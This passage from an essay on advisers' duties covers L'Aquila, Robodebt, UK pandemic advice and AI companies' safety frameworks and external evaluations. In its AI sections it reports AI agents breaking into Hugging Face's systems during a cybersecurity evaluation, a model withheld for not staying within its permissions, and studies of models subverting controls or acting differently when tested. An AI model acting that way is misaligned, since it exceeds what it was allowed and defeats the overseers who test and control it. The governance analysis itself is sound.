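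It is harder to say when an adviser should resign, because one who leaves quietly warns no one, and her successor may be more compliant. The student summary of Thompson's article mentions Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep it from someone who would do worse. Nearly anyone in a bad organisation can tell himself this, but it is more convincing if he can point to something he has prevented. At the least, an adviser should refuse to put her name to a statement she knows is false, and should resign if that is the only way to refuse.

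An adviser would normally disclose first to a body with the authority to investigate, such as an auditor or an ombudsman. Going to the press is easier to justify when the harm is serious, the evidence is good, and the official channels have failed or are part of the problem. The adviser may lose her career, which makes silence easier to forgive but doesn't make it right when strangers stand to lose much more.

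### The L'Aquila earthquake

Small tremors had shaken L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, for months when a panel of experts called the Major Risks Commission met on 31 March 2009. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* reports that in October 2012 a court sentenced six scientists on the panel and one government official each to six years in prison.

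According to Eos, an earth science magazine, prosecutors accused the seven of assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring the population, not of failing to predict the earthquake. They linked the poor assessment and false reassurance to 29 of the deaths. The official was Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department. Prosecutors said his reassuring statements had persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake.

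The trial judge explained the convictions in 943 pages. Physics World reports that he accused the defendants of taking part, consciously and uncritically, in a "media operation" that De Bernardinis's superior had ordered. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* adds that the court acquitted him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13. *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that Italy's highest court upheld both results a year later.

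The appeal depended partly on who was supposed to talk to the public. *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six* reports the defence's argument that this was the job of De Bernardinis and two other officials at the meeting, one of them the mayor. The prosecutor replied that the scientists were "an official commission". He said that none of the others at the meeting had answered when one of the scientists asked about the idea that the tremors were discharging energy, which people might take to mean that a large earthquake had become less likely.

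The courts seem to have been right to distinguish the man who reassured the public from the people who had sat in a meeting with him, because failing to interrupt is not enough for a criminal conviction. But if the prosecutor's account is accurate, any scientist who thought the idea was wrong and knew that officials would soon be speaking to frightened residents should have said so, which would have taken only one sentence. Any duty to correct the public statements afterwards would depend on whether the scientists had heard them in the six days before the earthquake.

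An accurate message would have been complicated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a destructive earthquake in the coming week is normally 1 in 100,000, and that the tremors have raised it to 1 in 1,000. A scientist can truthfully say both that a destructive earthquake is very unlikely and that it is a hundred times more likely than usual. By the rule for choosing between two mistakes, a family should leave home for the week if staying through an earthquake would be more than 999 times as bad as a needless week in a tent. In an ordinary week, the threshold would be 99,999 times. Some families would reasonably leave at the higher risk but not at the lower one, and an official who tells them not to worry has made that choice for them.

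### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. A computer took a person's earnings for the year from tax records and divided them by 26 to get a fortnightly average. It compared this average with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the person was asked to explain the difference, and people who couldn't show that their reports were right received a demand for money.

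Suppose a man earns $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, loses his job, and correctly reports no earnings during 13 fortnights on benefits. His average over the year is $1,000 a fortnight, so the system infers that he hid $1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights, or $13,000 in all.

In November 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reports that a later Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was designing the scheme. Social Services raised the need for new legislation early in 2015, but in March ministers approved a proposal that did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. The scheme continued until 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General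 advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government then cancelled the debts and repaid the money.

Some staff had doubts from the start. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director at Human Services who objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outsiders. Her director agreed but felt time pressure to push the proposal forward. Other public servants told the Royal Commission that they had felt silenced, and some left.

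The Royal Commission, under the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* quotes her describing the departments' lawyers as "remarkably passive". She was also alarmed that they left advice in draft and did not make sure senior officials saw it. If a draft with an unwelcome conclusion stays unfinished, managers can later say they never received final advice. According to RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*, the Royal Commission recommended that agencies finalise legal advice within three months, and that public servants who want to leave it in draft give their reasons.

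The case of Annette Musolino, chief counsel of Human Services, is less clear. By January 2017 newspapers were questioning whether the scheme was legal, and the Ombudsman was investigating it. On a Saturday the deputy secretary in charge of the scheme asked Musolino for quick advice, but wrote that she wasn't sure they needed outside lawyers yet and did not want to "scare the horses". Musolino answered that no existing advice covered the whole process and that the department could consider getting some. On the Monday she sent another deputy secretary a list of possible legal issues, including whether averaging was lawful when the department had no other information about a person's income. She recommended a full review if the department wanted assurance. She did not copy in the official who ran the scheme, and that official decided against a review.

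The Royal Commission found that Musolino had dishonestly held back advice she expected her superiors not to want. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed. It accepted that she had thought the scheme was legally defensible, though open to dispute, and that she had relied on the specialist lawyers below her. One of them had recommended outside advice in a note, but the version she probably received no longer included the recommendation. She said she would have pushed harder if she had believed there was a real problem, though she doubted she would have been brave enough to confront the official in charge.

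The National Anti-Corruption Commission was looking for dishonesty and declined to judge whether she had shown enough skill and care. She seems to have done something useful, but not quite enough to meet an adviser's duty to warn. She put the right question in writing to someone with authority. When no review followed, she could have sent a second email asking why. That would have taken two minutes, and the department had projected 866,857 of these interventions.

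Musolino had some excuse, as she was working round the clock and was reassured when the Ombudsman concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law. But according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. Misleading an overseer can also mislead everyone who relies on the overseer's conclusion. Musolino also relied too readily on her own staff. In 2018 she told a new head of department that a long-standing legal principle allowed officials to rely on the best evidence available at the time. No such principle exists, but she had taken it from the specialists' advice and believed it.

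Holding individuals to account took a long time. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in 2024 not to investigate them. After its inspector found that the anti-corruption commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, it reconsidered and began an investigation in 2025. In March 2026 it found that Wilson and Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services during the drafting of the 2015 proposal. It found that the other four, including Musolino and Scott Morrison, the minister at the time, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

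The two inquiries also differed over how far a minister may rely on advice. A document that Morrison approved in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal he submitted in March said it would not. The Royal Commission raised the possibility that he had dishonestly refrained from asking about the change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission answered that his portfolio had submitted 51 proposals, and that ministers working at such a pace had to trust what departments certified. If that is right, the officials who certify a proposal need to take great care, because nobody above them is likely to catch a mistake. The report suggests that similar proposals should reach ministers only with a written opinion from an independent lawyer. The Royal Commission had made recommendations along these lines, and by February 2026 the government had reported implementing them.

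### "Following the science"

During the pandemic, UK ministers took advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the public inquiry's report on political decisions, describes SAGE as giving scientific advice but not making policy. Yet ministers often said that they were "following the science". The inquiry concluded that such phrases gave the misleading impression that ministers were deciding solely on SAGE's advice, and that this may have contributed to the threats and abuse some experts received (reproduced in *Covid Inquiry*, a 2025 post on the local blog East Devon Watch).

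A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) in defence of SAGE called the phrase unhelpful if it hid the difference between advising and deciding. Scientists could estimate how many infections closing schools would prevent, but they could not discover how many weeks of lost schooling that was worth. A minister who presented the closure as a scientific finding avoided having to defend her judgement of that trade-off. The public could not easily see what else she had considered, because the process for economic and social advice was much more opaque than the one for scientific advice.

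Hallett also found weaknesses in the advice that blurred the line between advising and deciding. SAGE's minutes gave a single agreed view and left out dissent. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part in the modelling group, thought this could steer ministers toward a particular decision by giving them too few options. The minutes only occasionally recorded how confident the scientists were. Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, said they should have done so from the start. His deputy, Jonathan Van-Tam, defended the consensus, arguing that a prime minister given a range of opinions would ask which expert to believe and then rely on that one person.

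Both have a point. On balance Hallett thought the consensus worked, but she wants future minutes to state the level of confidence and explain the main uncertainties. She would also like advisers to offer a range of options, which she says is not the same as making policy. As the dispute over value judgements in risk assessment suggests, someone still has to choose which options to include. The modellers had to guess which measures ministers would tolerate, though ministers could have told them. One modeller, John Edmunds, said they had been slow to study lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable.

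Ministers often mistook scenarios, which describe what would happen under stated conditions, for forecasts. Suppose that in one scenario, cases double every week, nobody intervenes, and 1,000 daily cases become 16,000 in four weeks. If the government then imposes restrictions and cases reach only 3,000, the lower figure does not make the scenario wrong. In autumn 2020 the government used worst-case scenarios to help make the public case for a second lockdown, and newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers when the outcomes differed.

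The scientists were poorly placed to correct such mistakes. Information flowed one way, from SAGE to ministers through Whitty and the Chief Scientific Adviser, Patrick Vallance. One scientist said that advice seemed to vanish into a black hole. Advisers who don't know how their work is used can hardly object to its misuse, so most of this duty fell on the two men who briefed the Prime Minister. They repeatedly tried to explain the science to him. Vallance wrote in his diary that Boris Johnson was "bamboozled" and struggled with the idea of doubling times. Ministers are themselves responsible for understanding advice well enough to use it. Hallett found no evidence that ministers in Northern Ireland had even asked for the scientific papers.

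Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, critics of the UK's pandemic policy, think the inquiry was too lenient with scientific advisers. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025), they complain that the inquiry's report does not explain why the advisers failed to challenge assumptions that later proved wrong. This is a fair question about the duty of accuracy, but it is separate from who should have weighed infections against lost schooling. Even with perfect forecasts, ministers would still have had to make that choice.

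The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Core UK decision-making and political governance* recommends that, in emergencies like the pandemic, governments routinely publish the advice they receive, including economic and social advice, and the minutes of expert groups, unless there is a good reason not to. Readers could then see where the advice ended and the minister's own judgement began. In its March 2026 response, the UK government said that one of the failures at the time was not turning scientific advice into coherent policy in a transparent way.

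### Comparing the three failures

In L'Aquila, the assessors faced prison over a message an official had given. In the Robodebt departments, the people with doubts did not press them, or pressed them on someone who could ignore them. UK ministers presented their own choice as the experts' finding. A remedy for one of these failures may do little for another. Publishing minutes would help the public see what SAGE had and had not advised, but it would not have helped Australians if the legal advice never got beyond a draft. A deadline for finishing drafts would not have made anyone speak up at the L'Aquila meeting.

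The official findings are also a poor measure of an adviser's duties. The Italian courts asked whether the scientists had committed manslaughter, and the investigators in Australia asked whether officials had been corrupt. An adviser can fall well short of her duties without being guilty of either. Most of the lapses in these cases were small, such as a question nobody answered or a recommendation nobody followed up. Punishing such lapses severely could make matters worse, because an adviser who fears prison may warn about everything, and a decision-maker who receives warnings every week will soon stop reading them.

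### What a tool cannot do for itself

The fraud tool at the benefits agency is also an assessor. It can do some of the tasks that an adviser's duties involve, but it can't owe a duty to anyone, so a person has to make sure that someone does the remaining tasks.

| Duty | What the tool can do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Apply the same calculation to every claim | The supplier tests it before selling it, and the analyst tests it on the agency's own claims |
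| Stating uncertainty | Show a range beside the score, if its designers included one | The analyst checks that caseworkers understand the range |
| Warning | Raise the alarms that its designers thought of | The analyst tells the director about errors that no alarm covers |
| Correcting misuse | Very little, since it receives no information about what people do with a score | The supplier asks how the agency uses the scores, and the director corrects her staff and her press office |
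| Refusing or disclosing | Stop scoring under conditions that someone has specified | The supplier withdraws the tool, or an employee goes to an auditor |

When an organisation automates an assessment, it can lose some of these duties without noticing. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer usually tried to contact the person and looked for information elsewhere, such as from an employer. Officers averaged income only when this failed. The new system averaged the income of people who did not respond, without an officer first looking elsewhere. This removed a step that had protected people who had worked for only half the year. Two of the officials who developed the system honestly believed that nothing had changed in principle, because averaging was still the last resort.

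Unlike the agency's fraud score, a tool built on a language model might detect that a manager's instruction contradicted the manual, and object or refuse. Somebody would still have to decide who receives its objections and check whether it objects too often or too rarely. An ombudsman could ask it for an explanation, but a person would have to verify that explanation like any other output.

At the benefits agency, the supplier knows about the false flags and the director knows about her rule to suspend first, but seeing the danger requires knowing both. A human consultant who worked in the office would probably have learned of both and made the connection. With the tool, the director has to require the supplier to report known errors to the analyst, tell the analyst to report back on how caseworkers use the scores, and read what they send her.

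## Safety evaluators and executives at AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI systems divide the work much as the benefits agency does. Some employees test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and executives decide whether to keep training it and whether to release it. Outside organisations also test some models. Each company describes this division in a safety framework, which it writes and can change.

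### From test results to a release

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and one with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. A decision to release a model goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on the model. It has chosen in advance the scores that suggest a threshold.
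2. Staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees.
3. The advisory group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for deeper study, which may include tests by outsiders.
4. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers how the harm could happen, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.
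5. The advisory group judges whether the protections are sufficient. It then recommends release, different conditions or more protection.
6. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

The advisory group is an assessor because it cannot choose the response, but besides estimating risk, it commits to making its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the danger. Its advice therefore accounts for disruption to the business before any executive has weighed it. An executive who follows the recommendation may never learn that the group would have preferred a longer delay if it had not considered disruption.

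The Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives, as part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Peters reported in The Verge in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. Its independence is open to question. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from 2026, all but two of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the board of the for-profit company. One of those two is Zico Kolter, whom OpenAI named chair of the committee in 2024.

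OpenAI also wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet the laws of California and the European Union. In it, the company commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. One subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for compliance in California, and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible in the EU, where its directors oversee the risks. But when it discusses accepting a risk, OpenAI writes only that a model "may be approved", without saying by whom, so a regulator would know which company to contact but not who had accepted the risk.

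Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by the end of May (Anthropic, 2026). It now publishes Risk Reports on all its deployed models, and roadmaps with detailed safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that a Risk Report also gives the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. Anthropic can state in a Risk Report that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high and still continue developing and deploying its own models.

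Anthropic also has a body outside its management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 post, its trustees have no financial interest in the company and were to elect most of the board within four years. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers, which is an improvement on letting executives choose who checks them.

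| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Staff, and outsiders when OpenAI thinks it necessary and feasible | Staff, with some outside testers |
| Who judges the risk | The Safety Advisory Group, from staff reports | The company, in a Risk Report |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, and may consult outside experts | Outside reviewers examine some Risk Reports |
| Who decides | The company's leadership | The company, but the board and the Trust must approve the report if the decision relies partly on marginal risk |
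| Who can overrule | The board's safety committee can delay a launch | The board or the Trust, by refusing that approval |
| What the company publishes | Scope and results of tests and reasons for release, with redactions | Risk Reports and safety roadmaps, with redactions |

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

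### Pointing to competitors

"Marginal risk" in the table means the risk a company adds to what other companies have already created. OpenAI has a similar provision, under which it may lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, publicly admit the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

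This is a formal version of the excuse "someone else would have done it", which Thompson rejects for officials. It has some force here, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model, withholding a similar model protects few people. But every company can make the same comparison. If five companies in turn each release a model that raises the existing risk by a tenth, the total risk becomes 1.1⁵, or about 1.6 times what it was, even though each company considers its own addition marginal. Anthropic's requirement that the board and the Trust approve such reasoning at least makes named bodies responsible for noticing this cumulative increase.

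A company that writes its own rules can also change them when they become inconvenient. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the first version of its policy and found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in the new version. It disclosed the lapse voluntarily and gave a good reason for the extension, that hurried tests are worse tests, but it was still relaxing a deadline it had missed.

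### When assessors cannot rule a danger out

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it had no models with Critical capability and expected to update the framework before it had any. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, it said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). It had also paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

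OpenAI says it has treated models as over a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. This cautious policy rests on a value judgement about how much worse a missed danger is than a needless restriction. If a company wants to minimise expected harm and starts restricting models at a 10 per cent chance of Critical capability, it is counting a missed danger as nine times as bad as a needless restriction, or 99 times as bad if it starts at 1 per cent. "Could not rule out" is consistent with either probability, so outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI weighs the two mistakes.

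Anthropic met a similar difficulty in February 2026. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. This seems a sensible response to doubt, because the report no longer depended on whether assessors judged that the model had crossed the threshold.

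There is also a dispute about who assesses risk at OpenAI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. According to CTech's summary of the newspaper's report, existing groups took over the team's duties, with different groups responsible for cybersecurity and biological risks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration" between safety and model development.

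Like Brockman, the Red Book committee wanted assessors to work close to the people they advised, but it wanted them to write down their assessment before the decision. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI also needs to assign someone to combine the separate assessments, because a model could pose a tolerable risk in each one and still be too dangerous to release.

By November, OpenAI had added safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the advisory group "may" review these judgements and that the board's committee may oversee them. This wording seems to allow some reviews to end without reaching either body. In that case it matters who conducted them, particularly for models that only employees use.

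### What an outside test certifies

Companies have let outsiders test their models for some years. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions and final release candidates of its o3 model. It said it had worked with the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and with independent organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes when a model launches.

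Such tests can find faults that a company has missed, and they can also give the company something to cite as evidence that its model is safe. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments "help validate safety claims" and that it hoped to build trust by inviting them. A reader who learns that METR and a government institute tested a model may well conclude that they approved it. But an assessor who looked for one kind of fault has said nothing about the others, and may not have called the model safe even in the area she tested.

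Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of every 1,000, and an assessor reads 500 runs chosen at random. The chance that she sees nothing wrong is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. If she had put the chance that the model had this fault at 50 per cent, a clean result should lower her estimate only to about 38 per cent. She can truthfully report that she found no problem, and the company can truthfully announce it, but most readers would take this as stronger evidence of safety than it is.

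The timing of tests also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally, long before release. Much also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which nobody can learn by testing the model. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the deeper work it recommends, but the argument is sound regardless. A test just before release also comes when a delay is most expensive.

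### The Hugging Face reviews

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No user had asked for the break-in and the public had no access to the agents, so responsibility lay within OpenAI. The company investigated and published a report. It also invited in two staff members from the nonprofit METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

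Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how the outsiders worked. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. There was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt said afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

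The investigators therefore depended, like the caseworker, on a machine's summary of a file they had no time to read. Unlike him, they said so publicly, which lets readers decide how much weight to give their findings. An account from outsiders who had six days is still much better than none, but it can't establish that nothing else went wrong.

OpenAI wrote in November that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which means keeping a model in a closed-off computer environment. It now monitors its frontier models in most settings and red-teams its own containment. OpenAI conceded a weakness in its method, but it did not say in that account who had accepted the risk of running the evaluation that way, or whether an assessor had warned them.

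ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", and blames a culture that put growth and speed above safety and accountability. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, the inquiry should focus on the executives who set the pace of work, because one evaluator's mistake is unlikely to explain so many incidents.

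### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One of the principles gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding about how managers made a decision, where there is no comparable flaw to fix.

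In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* which four organisations it had chosen. It said the arrangements also supported its commitments under the September White House accord.

| Assessors | What they examine | Stage | A limit on their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Apollo Research, government institutes and others (2025) | The o3 model | Before release | OpenAI reported findings where it thought this possible and relevant |
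| METR and Redwood Research | The Hugging Face incident | Afterwards | Six days on site |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Training, testing and internal use | Restrictions on talking to employees and on publishing what they say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Training | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
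| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Tests late in development | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, set out the full terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have access to a handful of models and selected internal tests for six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for confidential information to be removed. Transluce may say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

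Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. They too can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes further terms. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo Research can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, the assessors may say so.

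None of this amounts to employee-like access, and Transluce says so about its own agreement. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If Apollo Research is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, its assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report that a manager decided to ignore a warning is unlikely to come forward under that rule.

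OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has some good reasons for caution, since thieves and competitors would value a model's weights and a company's research plans, but those reasons already existed in September, when Altman made his promise. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who has since left OpenAI, recalled watching assessors bargain for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why, given that promise, they were having these conversations at all. According to Mowshowitz, Balesni was one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly over information they shared in an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they could make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

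Mowshowitz thinks the work is worthwhile, but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. I think this is the most serious gap. The assessors will study models and tests, but they won't examine who in the company knew what, or who decided to go ahead.

### Whether outside assessors should have a veto

An outside assessor who finds a serious fault in an OpenAI model cannot stop the company from releasing it. One argument for giving outside assessors a veto is that, without one, the company can ignore their findings and still mention that it invited the assessors.

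There are good reasons not to give a safety assessor a veto. It would make her a decision-maker, and if a model she had passed later caused a disaster, the company could rightly say that she had approved it. She would have to weigh the benefits of a release as well as its dangers, which nobody appointed her to do. She would also be under great pressure, because a refusal could cost the company billions and the company could choose a more lenient assessor next time. The Red Book committee similarly wanted scientific reviewers' criticisms to be non-binding, so that the government agency would have to defend its own decision.

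However, the argument works only if assessors without a veto are independent. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on its requests for access and can end the relationship after the pilot. The assessors have therefore given up some independence without gaining any power over the decision. The argument also applies only to a veto held by the assessor. Someone else outside management can hold one, as OpenAI's board committee does for launches.

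Transluce's agreement connects the two. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to it. This is probably the agreement's most valuable provision, because even if the public learns nothing about an internal model, the committee's members will have read about it. If they let the company continue and someone suffers a harm the report described, they will not be able to claim they did not know about the risk. They would have even more to explain if they had to answer each serious finding in writing, but the agreement does not appear to require that.

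Transluce also warns that its assessment cannot replace other forms of public oversight. An assessor can do more to prevent misuse of her findings by stating plainly, in the same paragraph as the result, what she did not test. If a company's press office still quotes only half of that paragraph, she should publicly correct the omission, as any other adviser should.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

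A shelved release at OpenAI suggests that a company's own assessors can stop a model from going out. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI later confirmed that it was holding the model back and said it does this when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

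OpenAI's staff assessed the model, and the company accepted the consequences of the delay. This is how the arrangement should work, and it is evidence against the view that internal assessors are only there for show. But OpenAI attributes the decision only to "we", so outsiders cannot tell whether the advisory group recommended the delay, whether executives resisted, or whether the board's committee intervened. The company was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident. A delay without such scrutiny, when a competitor was about to release something similar, would be better evidence.

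When a test goes wrong, a company can shift responsibility to the evaluator. Meta attributed a 2026 testing incident to Irregular, a contractor formerly called Pattern Labs and one of the organisations that tested o3. Even if Irregular made the mistake, Meta may still share responsibility, because a client chooses its contractor and normally agrees what it may test, on which systems and under whose supervision. The people affected can fairly ask both companies for an explanation, even if Meta can also fairly ask Irregular for one.

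### What experts think, and what they can check

Researchers at MIT used the Delphi method to ask experts who should bear responsibility for various AI risks. In this method, experts usually answer in several rounds and see a summary of one another's answers between rounds. The results form a grid with a row for each risk and a column for each type of actor, such as developers, deployers and governments. Each cell shows how much responsibility the experts assigned to that actor for that risk, and a mark shows where they reached a consensus. A second chart compares each actor's responsibility for a risk with its vulnerability to that risk.

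The comparison is useful because the people most exposed to a risk, like the claimant at the benefits agency, often can't reduce it. We should read the answers as opinions about role responsibility, meaning who ought to manage a risk from now on. They don't establish who deserves blame for an incident. A grid of this kind also treats "developers" as a single actor, so it can't show how to divide responsibility between an evaluator who reported a danger and an executive who accepted it. Experts who agree about the "developers" column could disagree completely about that division.

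OpenAI has argued that some of these decisions do not belong to companies. In late 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems should exceed human abilities. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the limits could change as safety techniques improve, and that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and Brockman hold that society should decide how far AI may go, but leave open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

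They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. OpenAI has published its own models' figures, giving up some secrecy. The figures come from the company's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that they are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. A legislature that adopted such a limit would have the authority to decide, but it would depend on each company to report when a model had reached the limit.

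## Legal duties on overseers, users and suppliers

AI companies wrote their own safety frameworks, but organisations that use algorithms to decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit increasingly have to follow legislation. Some of the most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act, a provider is an organisation that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and a deployer is one that uses the system under its own authority. If the benefits agency were in the EU, it would be the deployer and its supplier would be the provider.

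The human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, migration control and access to essential services. A tool that recommends stopping welfare payments would very probably qualify.

### What the AI Act asks of each party

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the overseers must be able to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

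- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
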